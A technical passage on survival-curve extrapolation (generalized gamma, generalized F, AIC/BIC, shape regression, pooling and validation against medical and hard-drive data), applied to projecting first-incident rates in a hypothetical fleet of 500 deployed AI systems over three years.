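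Such a log-likelihood, plotted over the parameters, forms a long, almost level ridge. Fitting software climbs toward the highest point, and on a level ridge it may stop early, drift toward extreme values or reach an answer that depends on its starting values. *Some Computational Aspects to Find Accurate Estimates for the Parameters* (2017) describes this dependence on starting values for the GG. According to *Bayesian Inference of a Finite Population Mean Under Length-Biased Sampling* (2019), statisticians reported fitting problems between 1965 and 1980 and remarked that maximum likelihood estimates might not exist for samples of 400 or fewer. The example fleet is larger than that, with 500 deployments, but 460 of them are censored.

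Even complete records can leave Q very uncertain. Gotwalt and colleagues fitted a GG to a life test of ball bearings that ran until every bearing had failed. The estimate of Q was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 1.53. That interval includes both the log-normal (Q = 0) and the Weibull (Q = 1), whose hazards differ considerably in the long run.

They also tried the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the original records, with replacement, and refits the model each time. Their software kept Q between −12 and 12, and so many refits reached the upper limit that the 95% interval ended at 12. They got a more sensible interval, from −0.60 to 1.70, by giving every record a random positive weight instead of leaving some records out.

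The GF's fourth parameter, P, adds another direction in which the parameters can change with little effect on the fit. The log-logistic curve above is a GF with Q = 0 and P = 1, and it fits the example fleet about as well as any curve in the table. This probably helps explain why the GF sometimes failed to converge for Kearns and colleagues.

A different choice of parameters makes the search easier. The usual Weibull scale is the time by which 63% of units have failed, which is far beyond a record that ends when 8% have failed, so any error in the shape forces a large compensating error in the scale. Tian and colleagues replace that scale with an early quantile, such as the time by which half the recorded fraction of units has failed. In the example fleet, this is the time by which 4% of deployments have had an incident, about day 44. The likelihood then has a compact peak instead of a long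 ridge, and the software can find it. This fixes the numerical problem but leaves the fitted curve and its projection unchanged, so it adds no information about the third year.

### Intervals for a projection

Analysts usually attach an interval to a projection by simulation. Jackson's flexsurv software does it in four steps:

- Fit the curve by maximum likelihood.
- Compute the covariance matrix of the estimates, which is the inverse of the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak.
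- Draw thousands of parameter sets from a normal distribution with that center and covariance.
- Calculate S(1,095) for each set, and take the range that holds the middle 95%.

For a Weibull fit to the example fleet, one can do this almost by hand. The logarithm of H(90) has a standard error of 1/√40. The shape has a standard error of k/√40, and the two errors are nearly independent. Since log H(T) = log H(τ) + k log(T/τ), the standard error of log H(T) is

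√[(1 + (k log(T/τ))²)/N].

With k = 1, T = 1,095 and τ = 90, this comes to 0.43, and the 95% interval for the chance of a first incident within three years is 36% to 90%. The formula also helps in deciding how to spend a monitoring budget. Doubling the fleet to 1,000 deployments would narrow the interval to 43–84%. Monitoring the same 500 for 180 days would narrow it further, to 47–80%, because a longer window both collects more incidents and leaves less time to project over.

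The third step uses a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few failures. Gotwalt and colleagues used four methods to calculate an upper 95% limit for the Weibull shape parameter from the same six aircraft engine failures. They got 5.67 from the normal approximation, 3.58 from the likelihood itself, 6.54 from the ordinary bootstrap and 4.40 from the weighted bootstrap.

More seriously, the simulation varies the parameters but never the family. If the operator fits a constant hazard to the example fleet, the interval for the three-year figure is 52% to 75%. The log-logistic curve with shape 1 gives 43% to 59%. Each interval excludes the other curve's central estimate, although the operator can't tell from the record which curve is right. The constant hazard gives a narrower interval than the Weibull because it assumes the shape instead of estimating it.

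The estimated uncertainty can stay constant or even shrink as a forecast reaches further ahead, though one would expect it to grow. In the constant-hazard example from Kearns and colleagues, the standard error of the hazard stays at 0.14 under the exponential and shrinks from 0.17 at six months to 0.04 at four years under the log-logistic. The standard error of mean survival was about seven times as large under the Gompertz (0.36 years) as under the exponential (0.05 years).

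This matters when someone uses the interval to decide whether to collect more data. Kearns and colleagues also ran a hypothetical drug appraisal in which only the log-normal and log-logistic curves supported funding the drug. With three of the other curves, the gamma, Weibull and Gompertz, the estimated value of further research was £0 per patient. No likely parameter values within each of those families would have changed the decision, so the calculation gave no reason to check whether the family was right.

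One remedy is to average over families. *Sticky Manifold Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo for Bayesian Model Averaging* (Shiba, Hardcastle and Kamatani, 2026) averages over the GG and four of its special cases to project mean survival over 30 years from a trial of 810 leukemia patients with four years of data. With both trial arms in one model, the control group's estimated mean survival was 18.2 years under the log-normal, with an interval from 15.7 to 20.5. Averaging over the five models gave 13.9 years, with an interval from 8.8 to 19.5.

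The averaged interval is more than twice as wide and surely reflects the uncertainty better, but it depends on the initial weight given to each family. When Shiba and colleagues modeled the arms separately and gave the log-normal half of the initial weight for the control group, the estimated benefit of the treatment fell from 3.6 years to 2.7, which they note could be enough to reverse a funding decision. Averaging also covers only the curves chosen for it. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* objects that none of these curves need resemble the real hazard, and that nobody knows the right weights.

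### Choosing a family by AIC or BIC

Analysts often choose between families by a score that rewards fit and penalizes parameters. With K parameters, n observations and maximized likelihood L, the two common scores are

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

BIC = −2 log L + K log n.

A lower AIC or BIC is better. An extra parameter lowers the AIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. It lowers the BIC if the increase is more than half of log n, which is 3.1 for 500 deployments. The two scores can therefore favor different models. In the constant-hazard simulation by Fu and colleagues, the Weibull had the lowest AIC and the exponential had the lowest BIC.

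With censored data, the right choice of n is not obvious. *A Fast Divide-and-Conquer Sparse Cox Regression* (2018) cites a result by Volinsky and Raftery that, for the Cox model, the BIC comes closer to the Bayesian comparison it is meant to approximate when n counts only the events. For the example fleet, that would lower n from 500 to 40 and the required gain from 3.1 to 1.8.

Suppose the incidents come early and the Weibull estimate of the shape is 0.7. The log-likelihood is then about 2.9 higher than for a constant hazard. The AIC favors the Weibull, as does the BIC with n = 40, and the three-year projection under that model is 38%. The BIC with n = 500 narrowly favors the constant hazard, which gives a projection of 64%. The convention used to count observations therefore changes the projection by 26 percentage points.

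With hundreds of events, AIC scores can clearly separate some model families. In Jackson's breast cancer data, the GG had an AIC of 1,585 and the Weibull 1,632, which leaves little doubt that the GG describes the follow-up period better. A spline, a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces, had an AIC within three points of the GG's.

But the likelihood depends only on what happened up to the last observation, so neither score can penalize a curve for being wrong after that. The constant hazard and the log-logistic with shape 1 have one free parameter each, and the two models' AICs differ by less than a tenth of a point if the example fleet's incidents are evenly spread. Cross-validation, which tests a model on observations left out of the fit, has the same limitation when those observations come from the same window. Jackson compared three models of a treatment's effect in a five-year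 cancer trial. Their cross-validation scores were 1,156, 1,157 and 1,160, but the 95% interval for the survival gained over 20 years was −0.2 to 2.6 years under one model and −1.2 to 4.1 years under another.

### The hazard after the window

Data from a 90-day window alone are compatible with any hazard after day 90. The log-likelihood depends on h(t) and H(t) only up to each deployment's last observed time, which is never later than day 90. Halving or doubling the example fleet's hazard after that day therefore leaves the probability of the record unchanged.

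Monitoring a million deployments for 90 days would give the operator a very precise estimate of the hazard on each of those days, but no observations of day 91. A Weibull model fitted to these data would still put a very narrow interval around the three-year figure, because its formula ties the hazard on day 1,095 to the hazard in the first 90 days. If that relationship is wrong, more data narrow the interval without making the projection more accurate.

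A model can assume a weaker link between the hazard during the observed period and the hazard afterwards. Jackson's survextrap software models the hazard as a spline and lets it keep changing after the data end, on the mild assumption that it changes smoothly. For the control group in the same cancer trial, Jackson estimated the average survival time within 20 years. The estimate was 5.12 years (interval 4.01 to 6.71) with the hazard held constant after year five, and 5.11 years (interval 3.77 to 7.14) when it was allowed to vary.

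The wider interval also depends on assumptions. The analyst chooses how sharply the hazard may bend and where to place the spline's knots, and Jackson notes that the exact amount of uncertainty is sensitive to the knots' locations. This choice had a limited effect for the cancer patients because most had died by the end of the trial. It would matter far more in the example fleet, where 92% of deployments are still incident-free when monitoring stops.

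## What does regression on the shape parameters add?

So far, every deployment in the fleet has had the same curve. Operators usually also want to compare groups, such as deployments of a new model version and an old one. Regression allows this by letting the curve's parameters depend on covariates, the recorded characteristics of each deployment. For an AI system, these could include the model version, the use case, the tools the system is allowed to use without asking first, and the share of its outputs that a person reviews. The models here assume that a deployment's covariates stay fixed, so deployments updated during the monitoring window need other methods.

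Most regression models let covariates change one parameter, which moves or stretches the whole hazard curve. Regression on the shape parameters also lets covariates change the curve's shape, so the gap between the hazards of two system versions can widen, close or reverse over time.

### Proportional hazards and accelerated failure time

In a proportional-hazards model, a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same number r at every age, so h₁(t) = r × h₀(t) and S₁(t) = S₀(t)^r. If human review halves the example fleet's constant hazard, the chance of a first incident within three years falls from 64% to 40%.

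In an accelerated failure time model, a covariate multiplies every failure time by a factor a, so S₁(t) = S₀(t/a) and h₁(t) = h₀(t/a)/a. Letting μ alone depend on covariates gives this model in both the GG and the GF. Jackson fitted an accelerated Weibull model to the breast cancer data, with the patients in three prognostic groups. The median time to death or recurrence was 8.8 years in the good group, 4.7 in the medium group and 2.6 in the poor group. In this model, the ratios to the good group's times, 0.54 for the medium group and 0.30 for the poor group, are the same at every percentile.

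For a Weibull curve with shape k, the two models are the same, with r = a^(−k). For other curves they differ, especially in the tail. The log-logistic curve that fits the example fleet has hazard 1/(1,035 + t). If a new version doubles every failure time, its hazard is half the old version's at launch, 67% at three years and 82% at ten. The ratio tends to 1 in every GF with P above 0 and in every GG with Q at or below 0, but in a GG with positive Q the gap is permanent. Analysts therefore determine how long a version's advantage lasts when they choose the family, before they estimate any coefficient.

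*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies these models to language models, measuring the time to the first inconsistent answer in a multi-turn conversation. The risk changed during the conversation, and accelerated failure time models did better than proportional-hazards models. A Weibull version could warn of most failures several turns ahead, with few false alarms. These forecasts cover only a single conversation, whose complete outcome is soon available.

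### A separate equation for each parameter

The general model gives each parameter its own equation. With covariates x, the equations for the GF are:

- μ = a₀ + a·x
- log σ = b₀ + b·x
- Q = c₀ + c·x
- log P = d₀ + d·x

The GG omits the last line. The logarithms keep σ and P positive. Jackson calls σ, Q and P the ancillary parameters. If their coefficients b, c and d are all zero, the model becomes an accelerated failure time model.

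The Weibull case shows what the extra coefficients do. If two groups have shapes k₀ and k₁, and R is the ratio of their hazards at day 90, then

h₁(t)/h₀(t) = R × (t/90)^(k₁ − k₀).

The hazard ratio rises forever if k₁ is the larger shape and falls forever if it is the smaller, so the hazards cross exactly once unless the shapes are equal. If a new version has half the old version's hazard at day 90 but a shape 0.3 higher, the hazards cross at about day 907, and the new version is more failure-prone after that.

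Burke and MacKenzie (2019), in *Multi-Parameter Regression Survival Modelling*, derive the same result in a different notation, with a scale coefficient and a shape coefficient for each covariate. The scale coefficient compares the groups' cumulative hazards at time 1, so its value depends on whether time is measured in days or years. In their simulations, the estimates of the two coefficients were strongly correlated. Burke and MacKenzie recommend testing both coefficients together, because separate tests can mislead. In their lung cancer data, smoking status was not significant in the separate tests of scale and shape, but it was significant in the joint test.

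In a GG with positive Q, the late hazard is approximately proportional to t^(Q/σ − 1), so the hazard ratio between two groups eventually goes to zero or infinity unless they have the same Q/σ. In a GF with P above 0, each group's hazard eventually falls as c/t, and the ratio levels off at c₁/c₀. Either limit may be quite different from the ratio during the monitoring window.

*Semiparametric multi-parameter regression survival modelling* (2019) presents a model in which both μ and σ depend on covariates, without assuming a parametric family for the baseline hazard. It connects crossing survival curves to differences in σ. Leaving the baseline free makes the comparison more robust inside the monitoring window, but as with the Cox model, the baseline can't be projected beyond that window.

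Shape regression sometimes amounts to fitting each group separately. This happens when model version is the only covariate and every parameter depends on it, because the likelihood then splits into one factor per version. One version's incidents don't help to estimate another's curve. The regression pools information across groups only when they share something, such as a common Q. With four yes-or-no covariates in every equation, a GG has 15 coefficients and a GF has 20, so the example fleet's 40 incidents would supply two or three incidents per coefficient.

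### Results on patients and simulated data

Jackson's flexsurv software accepts covariates on any parameter. In the breast cancer data, the generalized gamma model with the lowest AIC (1,585.1) let only μ depend on prognostic group. Letting σ depend on the group as well added two parameters and raised the log-likelihood by 1.4, so the AIC rose to 1,586.4. Even with 299 events, there was no good reason to let σ vary by group.

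Burke and MacKenzie found larger differences among 855 lung cancer patients, 673 of whom died, when they compared four treatments with palliative care. Letting the Weibull shape depend on treatment lowered the AIC from 3,934 to 3,896. Radiotherapy patients had a lower hazard at first, but the advantage disappeared after about seven months. Under a proportional-hazards model, the estimated benefit would have been constant. However, the patients were not randomly assigned, and many of those chosen for surgery were younger and healthier. Operators face the same problem if they reserve human review for their riskiest customers.

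Parmsurv, the program by Fu and colleagues, brings regression on ancillary parameters to the statistical software SAS. The standard SAS procedure fits a GG with covariates on location only, and it has no GF. Parmsurv also offers:

- case weights,
- separate fits by stratum, which it then averages,
- predictions beyond the data with confidence bands, and
- "sandwich" standard errors, which stay valid under some kinds of model error.

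Sandwich standard errors better reflect how much the estimates would vary from sample to sample, but they don't correct the hazard the model projects beyond the monitoring window.

Fu and colleagues simulate 100 lifetimes with constant hazards, in which age and sex affect only the location. They also fit these data with a GG that lets σ depend on age and sex, and Q on sex. The three extra coefficients raise the log-likelihood by only 0.2, and the AIC worsens from 122.0 to 127.6. The estimated effect of being female on Q is −0.30 with a standard error of 0.81, which is also consistent with no effect or a positive one. The true effect of sex on location is 0.5, which the simpler GG estimates as 0.45 with a standard error of 0.22. With shape regression, the estimate falls to 0.34 and the standard error rises to 0.38, so the estimate is no longer clearly different from zero.

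Extending those fitted curves would increase the error. At average age, Q/σ is about 1.66 for men and 1.00 for women, so the men's fitted hazard eventually rises as t^0.66 while the women's stays roughly level. The ratio between them therefore grows without limit, whereas in the simulation it was constant.

Model selection can also keep covariates that have no effect. Burke and MacKenzie simulated Weibull data with ten covariates and used the AIC to select which ones affected scale and shape. The AIC selected each irrelevant covariate about 20% of the time, whatever the sample size. At that rate, an operator who tested four irrelevant covariates would have a 59% chance of including at least one, if the errors were independent. The BIC selected fewer irrelevant covariates but missed more real effects. A small false shape effect does little harm within the monitoring window, but over several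 years it can become the largest difference between two groups.

*Statistical Considerations for Evaluating Treatment Effect under Various Non-proportional Hazard Scenarios* tested the GG and GF on data in which the hazard ratio changes over time. It simulated 10,000 trials based on each of three published cancer trials and counted how often each model detected the treatment effect.

| Pattern in the trial | GG | GF |
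|---|---|---|
| Survival curves cross early | about 88% | 22% |
| Effect is delayed | about 80% | 47% |
| Effect diminishes | 71% | nearly 100% |

The GF's estimates of the survival difference also tended to be more biased at late times. However, both models let treatment affect only the location. In the trial with a diminishing effect, the simulated hazard ratio rose from 0.45 to 4.8, which a model can't reproduce well by stretching time by a single factor. The results show that a flexible family doesn't make up for a rigid treatment effect, but not whether regression on σ, Q or P would have done better.

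### Two versions with 20 incidents each

Suppose 277 of the example fleet's deployments run an old version and 223 run a new one, and each group has 20 incidents in 90 days. The Weibull shape is 1.0 for the old version and 0.8 for the new one. At day 90, both versions have a hazard of about 0.0008 per day.

The estimated shapes differ because of when the incidents happened. The old version had about 10 of its 20 incidents in the first 45 days, and the new version had about 12. By the k/√N formula, the shapes have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.18, so their difference has a standard error of √(0.22² + 0.18²), or about 0.29. This is larger than the difference of 0.2.

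At three years, the estimated hazard ratio is (1,095/90)^(−0.2) = 0.61, so the new version appears to have a 39% lower hazard. The 95% range for the difference in shape is −0.76 to 0.36, which gives hazard ratios from roughly 0.15 to 2.5. This range assumes that the two versions' hazards are known to be equal at day 90. The operator has to estimate those hazards from the same incidents, and allowing for that widens the range to about 0.07 to 5. Each version would need about 160 incidents before a difference of 0.2 in shape reached two standard errors.

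The shape coefficients matter most because they contribute the difference in shape times log(t/90) to the log hazard ratio. An error of 0.29 in that difference has no effect on the hazard ratio at day 90 but changes it by a factor of 2 at three years.

The operator could instead assume that both versions have the same shape parameter, which is then estimated at 0.89. Separate shapes raise the log-likelihood by only 0.25, so the model with a common shape has the lower AIC. The operator could also assume a shared tail, in which each version keeps its own curve up to day 90 and both follow the same hazard afterward. The last row of the table uses the old version's constant hazard as the shared tail.

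| Assumption | Old version, first incident by day 1,095 | New version, first incident by day 1,095 | Hazard ratio at day 1,095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shapes | 60% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common shape of 0.89 | 50% | 58% | 1.25 |
| Shared hazard after day 90 | 60% | 61% | 1 |

The new version looks better under the first assumption and worse under the second, and the record doesn't show which assumption is correct. With a common shape, the 95% range for the hazard ratio is about 0.67 to 2.3 at every age, which is much narrower because the model assumes that the ratio never changes. An operator choosing between these versions would do better to compare their incidents over the 90 days (7.2% against 9.0%) than to rank them by their third-year estimates.

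### The power generalized Weibull alternative

Burke and colleagues limit the number of shape coefficients in a different way. Their adapted power generalized Weibull model has the cumulative hazard H(t) = λ × H₀((φt)^γ; κ). Covariates on λ give proportional hazards, and covariates on φ give accelerated failure time. The power γ corresponds to 1/σ in the GG, and κ, like Q, determines the baseline family.

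They recommend putting covariates on either λ or φ, and on γ if needed, while keeping κ the same for everyone. The closest GG model has covariates on μ and σ and the same Q for everyone. Using λ and φ together makes estimation very unstable. In simulations with 1,000 people and a log-logistic baseline, estimating λ as well as φ raised the standard error of log φ from 0.15 to 6.9.

On the same lung cancer data, regression on γ mattered much more than the choice between λ and φ. With covariates on only one scale parameter, the proportional-hazards model had an AIC 53 points above the best model's, and the accelerated-failure-time model had one 27 points above. Adding covariates on γ brought both within about two points of the best. The framework can also show that a Weibull baseline fits poorly. In the proportional-hazards version, the Weibull baseline's AIC was 58 points higher than the flexible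 one's.

Their melanoma example shows how much long-run estimates can depend on where a covariate enters the model. In a trial with 284 patients, the proportional-hazards and accelerated versions had AICs within two points of each other. The proportional-hazards version estimated that 30% of patients with treatment and 18% without would never relapse or die. The accelerated version estimated 22% in both groups, because stretching time cannot change that share.

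Groups with the same κ can still have different tails. If κ is above 0 and two groups have different values of γ, the ratio of their hazards goes to zero or infinity. The framework makes estimation easier, but the problem in the two-version example therefore remains.

### Versions with no history

A newly released version has no incidents from which to estimate its shape parameter. After 30 days and five incidents, an estimated shape near 1 has a standard error of about 0.45, and the data cover only the first month of use. Treating the version number as a numerical covariate would give an estimate at release by extending the trend across earlier versions, but this means extrapolating across versions as well as over time.

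Partial pooling is a compromise between fitting one shape to all versions and fitting each version's shape separately. It treats the versions' shapes as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward the average, most strongly for versions with few incidents. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) sets up a Weibull model of this kind for products with several subpopulations, where both an early failure quantile and σ can vary across subpopulations.

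Suppose shapes typically vary by 0.1 (one standard deviation) from version to version. In the two-version example, pooling then shrinks the estimated difference from 0.2 to 0.04. The hazard ratio at three years becomes 0.91, with a range of 0.49 to 1.7. This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1, which can't be estimated from two versions. It has to come from many earlier versions with long records, or from judgment.

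Hard drives provide a test, because Amer and Long had 99 drive models to pool. In their basic model, all drives share one age curve, and each drive model has its own multiplier. Observed failures outweigh the prior estimate of a multiplier fairly quickly, since that estimate counts for only about as much as 1.3 failures. For drive models with no history, the prior estimates predicted 769 failures over nine test years, but 126 occurred. Two large Seagate models in a single year accounted for most of that error.

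Amer and Long then let the wear-out part of the curve vary by drive model, with partial pooling. This fitted the past data better but failed as a forecast. It predicted 4,471,820 failures for 2019, and 2,048 occurred. Nearly all of the excess came from one Toshiba model that was introduced in 2018 and had eight failures in the training data. Its wear-out exponent, estimated from those eight failures, was 11.99, so its estimated cumulative hazard grew almost as the twelfth power of age.

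Fully Bayesian versions, which average over the uncertainty in each drive model's exponent, avoided an error that large, but their median forecasts, summed over the nine years, were still 50% to 73% too high. A version with a common wear-out exponent came within 4%. However, the versions with separate exponents assigned higher probability to the counts that occurred, so a standard predictive score would have ranked them higher.

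One of these versions also had an infinite expected number of failures, because it gave the exponents a log-normal distribution, which allows very large values with small probability. For a drive model with no records beyond four years, no data rule those values out, and the failures they imply at later ages grow so fast that the average is infinite. An operator who pools shapes across AI versions should therefore cap how steep a hazard can be, and check what the model predicts for a version with almost no data.

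The common curve fitted only about half of the large drive models well. In several others, failures were few for years and then rose sharply, at around age four in two models and age six in another. The hazard curves of those models did differ in shape, but their early records showed little sign of it.

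## How accurate have such projections been when the outcome became known?

Checking a three-year projection means waiting three years and counting incidents under the same definition throughout. Today's AI agents haven't been in service long enough for anyone to do that many times. Medicine has longer records, since cancer registries follow patients for decades and drug trials often publish updated results years after the first ones. Researchers can therefore fit a curve to only the early years and compare its projection with what happened later. The hard-drive forecasts by Amer and Long are a rare check of this kind outside medicine.

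Relative to the length of their data, medical projections extend about as far as the example fleet's, which covers three years, or 12 times the 90 days of monitoring. Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2020), in *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, cite a review of British cancer appraisals from 2017 in which the average horizon was 31 years, or 15 times the median follow-up. The fleet's share of failures, 8%, is also low by medical standards. *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data*, which covers 301 appraisals, classes data as "highly immature" when up to 20% of patients have had an event.

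### Simulated trials with a known truth

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true curve and can repeat the trial as often as needed. Gallacher and colleagues reconstructed patient data from the published curves of four cancer trials and fitted an exponential, a Weibull and a GG to each. They treated each of the 12 fitted curves as the truth, generated 10,000 datasets from it, and censored them as the real trial had been. They then fitted eight models, including the GG and the GF, to each dataset to estimate the restricted mean survival time, which is the average event-free time up to the horizon used in the original appraisal. They counted how often an estimate came within 10% of the true value.

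That margin is fairly generous. For the example fleet under a constant hazard, a 10% error in the three-year average would give a first-incident probability of 55% or 72% instead of the true 64%.

One of the four trials closely resembles the fleet. It tested the breast cancer drug pertuzumab, and 171 of 2,400 patients (7.1%) relapsed or died within 48 months. The horizon was 52 years, 13 times as long. In the scenario below, the true hazard is constant and the true average is 377 months.

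| Fitted model | Parameters | Estimates within 10% of the truth | Middle 90% of estimates (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 99% | 354–401 |
| Gamma | 2 | 77% | 322–424 |
| Weibull | 2 | 71% | 311–429 |
| Log-logistic | 2 | 56% | 363–451 |
| Gompertz | 2 | 13% | 149–541 |
| Log-normal | 2 | 0.1% | 444–502 |
| Generalized gamma | 3 | 29% | 250–489 |
| Generalized F | 4 | 3% | 49–517 |

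The GG usually missed the right answer because the data did not constrain its extra parameters enough, although it includes the exponential and so could have been right every time. The GF did worse. On this trial's data, it fitted without an error or warning in as few as 17% of runs, and the 3% in the table covers only the successful fits. Its average estimate was just 5% too low, but some individual estimates were absurd, such as 49 months, which implies that nearly everyone relapses or dies soon after the data end.

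The log-normal model's estimates clustered tightly around a value 26% too high, so their narrow spread did not indicate accuracy. When Gallacher and colleagues fitted the same models to data with complete follow-up, even the log-normal came within 10% of the true value in 98% of runs, so it could describe the whole curve reasonably well when none of it had to be extrapolated.

The example fleet's estimates would be less precise with 40 incidents instead of 171. If the hazard is constant, a constant-hazard fit would come within 10% of the true three-year average in about 87% of repetitions, and a Weibull fit would do so in only about half.

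### When the truth is a generalized gamma

An operator might accept those results and still prefer the GG because real hazards are seldom constant. Gallacher and colleagues also tested the GG on data generated from a GG.

The trial with the largest share of events tested pembrolizumab, another cancer drug, and 79% of its patients had progressed or died. The hazard dropped sharply after two months. Only the GG and the GF could follow that drop with any success, and most of the other models never came within 10% of the true average of 12.0 months. The GG came that close in only 26% of runs, and the middle 90% of its estimates ran from 7.7 to 19.2 months.

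The GG had the lowest AIC in 94% of runs and the lowest BIC in 92%, so an analyst using either score would nearly always have picked the right family. The difficulty was that the average depended heavily on a minority of patients who went a long time without progression, and the record contained little information about how long.

In the simulations based on the pertuzumab trial, AIC and BIC also rarely picked the true model. When the truth was a generalized gamma (GG), the exponential had the lowest AIC in 42% of runs and the lowest BIC in 86%, while the GG had the lowest in only 5% and 4%. Picking the GG every time would hardly have helped, since its estimate was within 10% of the true value in just 20% of runs, compared with 65% for the gamma, which was the wrong family. The true curve was almost a Weibull, so a two-parameter model could come close to it with much less estimation error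 than the three-parameter GG.

Gallacher and colleagues conclude that BIC is the better guide when follow-up is mature. BIC does well partly because it tends to select simple models, which helps when the true model is simple. In the constant-hazard pertuzumab scenario, the model with the lowest BIC gave an estimate within 10% of the true value in 93% of runs, compared with 67% for the model with the lowest AIC. When the true model was a Weibull, the BIC figure fell to 25%. Estimates were also no more reliable when the two scores agreed. In the constant-hazard pembrolizumab scenario, estimates were within 10% in 83% of the runs where AIC and BIC agreed, and in 84% when the analyst always followed BIC.

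### Cancer registries cut short

The simulations have an artificial advantage because the true curve always belonged to one of the fitted families, which is not guaranteed for real patients.

Chen, Leontyeva and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks*, studied Swedish patients with one of five types of cancer, diagnosed between 1981 and 1990 and followed until 2020. They divided the patients by age into 15 cohorts of 218 to 29,749 people. They cut the records off at two, three, five and ten years and fitted three spline models and six standard models, which included the GG but not the GF.

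Projections of ten-year survival from two years of data had errors ranging from −67 to +27 percentage points. An error of −67 points is possible only where at least 67% of patients survived, so it must have come from either breast cancer patients under 60 or melanoma patients under 60. About 8% of the first cohort and 6% of the second had died within two years, close to the share of systems that failed in the example fleet. Both cohorts were large, with roughly 1,300 and 360 deaths by then. Even so, one model projected ten-year survival of about zero when it was actually 67% (if the cohort was breast cancer), or 11% when it was actually 79% (if it was melanoma).

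Projections were much more accurate with five years of data. The spline models' errors were between −4.9 and +4.6 points, and the standard models' errors were larger. The next table gives the number of cohorts in which the projected average survival over ten years was within 0.1 years of the observed value. The spline column is for the version that performed best with five years of data.

| Years of data | Exponential | Generalized gamma | Spline |
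|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| 3 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| 5 | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

More data hardly helped the exponential because its shape is fixed. The GG and the spline needed several years of data before their flexibility became useful. The exponential's early lead also makes it look more accurate than it was, because a curve that is too low at first and too high later can still have the right average. With two years of data, its estimate of ten-year survival was within one point of the actual figure in only four cohorts.

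Cohorts of several thousand patients are often unavailable. In *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data*, Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023) studied 1,853 Dutch patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in six groups of 122 to 637. They set the first cutoff three years after enrollment began. By then, only 25 and 29 patients had died in the two trial groups, fewer than the fleet's 40 incidents. For the group given thalidomide, estimates of average survival ranged from 5 to 22.5 years depending on the model. Patients in that group were 74 on average, so the highest estimate implied an average age at death of about 96.

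Enrollment was still under way at that first cutoff, so most of these patients had been observed for much less than three years. An operator who keeps adding customers during a 90-day window would likewise have observed most of them for much less than 90 days.

Errors shrank as follow-up lengthened, most of all between three and six years, and were low for every treatment from eight years on. Splines had no clear advantage in groups of this size. Bakker and colleagues then used a stricter measure of error that counted only survival time after the cutoff among patients still alive at that point. Longer follow-up reduced this error much less. Some models still had large errors even when only 30–40% of patients were censored, or when more than 100 had died.

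The stricter measure, which covers only the projected period, is the one that matters to an operator who already knows what happened in the first 90 days. An average over the whole period includes the observed part, which any decent curve fits well. Longer follow-up therefore improves that average partly by leaving less to project, while accuracy over the projected part improves more slowly.

### Hazards that changed after the data ended

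In some diseases, nearly every model erred in the same direction. Immunotherapy drugs help the immune system attack a tumor, and a minority of patients do well for many years. Early trial data include the deaths of the other patients but little of this long-term survival. In *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit*, Monnickendam compared projections from early results with later follow-up of the same trials. Of 271 projections, 184 were too low. Estimates of mean survival rose by more than 20% in 122 of 270 cases once longer follow-up was available.

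Averaging over several families doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Nor does a wide range of estimates necessarily contain the truth.

Cure models, which assume that some patients will never have the event, have had mixed results. In *Survival Extrapolation in Cancer Immunotherapy*, a cure model fitted to data with at least three years of follow-up came close to the observed five-year survival, while standard and spline models were substantially too low. In Monnickendam's larger comparison, the cure models' results varied a great deal with the formula chosen, and Monnickendam advises against fitting them to immature data. With such data, a cure model has to estimate the share of patients who will never have the event before the survival curve has levelled off.

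*what about a latent cure model* examines a cell therapy for childhood leukemia, with a median follow-up of 39 months at the first analysis and 79 months at the second. Deaths accelerated between the two analyses, and only the more flexible spline models had projected the decline in overall survival.

*Parametric Survival Extrapolation of Early Survival Data in Economic Analyses* (Everest, Blommaert and colleagues) compared projections from 32 cancer drug trials with updated results. Each projection used the curve that best fitted the trial's early data. The average absolute error was 3.2 months (100% in relative terms) for overall survival and 2.8 months (23%) for survival without progression. Errors grew with the time extrapolated and with the share of patients censored.

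These results don't support any one family as an operator's default. For immunotherapy, Monnickendam found that the log-normal and log-logistic estimates changed least as data accumulated, and recommends them as a pragmatic choice. Both models assume a hazard that eventually falls, as it does for immunotherapy patients. But under the constant hazard in the pertuzumab simulation, the log-normal was the least accurate of the eight models.

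### Two hip replacements

Most of these studies concern disease. Hip prostheses are a closer comparison to deployed AI systems because they are manufactured products that wear out or come loose. An earlier study had compared two prostheses using eight years of data and projected their failures. *The "hazards" of extrapolating survival curves* (Davies, Briggs and colleagues, 2013) checked those projections against eight more years of data.

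For one prosthesis, the projection was very good for the full 16 years. For the other it was much poorer, and allowing the ratio of the two hazards to change over time didn't fix this. The failure curves also crossed, which cast doubt on the original comparison. The projections extended to only twice the length of the data. Both prostheses had the same follow-up and the same kind of analysis, so a surgeon in year eight could not have told from the study design which projection to trust.

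Comparisons between two versions of an AI system can also be wrong, because errors in the two projected curves can add up. If the curves cross, the ranking of the versions reverses. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* found that projected differences between treatments were accurate if the analyst made a reasonably accurate assumption about how the treatment effect would change. For a new product, the analyst has to forecast that change.

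### What the accurate projections had in common

Two recent studies include some accurate projections. In *Adaptive spline-based weighting functions for blended survival curve extrapolation*, Chen and Grazian (2026) projected survival from three years to ten for American patients whose cancer had spread. They compared four simple families, excluding the GG. The best family in each group had an average error of 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points for colorectal and pancreatic cancer, compared with 4.6 to 9.7 for melanoma.

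Those small errors come from the best family, which Chen and Grazian identified after seeing the outcome. An analyst with three years of data can't do that. Very few of the colorectal and pancreatic patients survived for ten years (6.6% and 1.5%), against 17% of the melanoma patients. A survival curve that is already near zero can't fall much further, which limits the error in projecting it. In the example fleet, 92% of deployments have yet to have a first incident, so the curve can still fall a long way.

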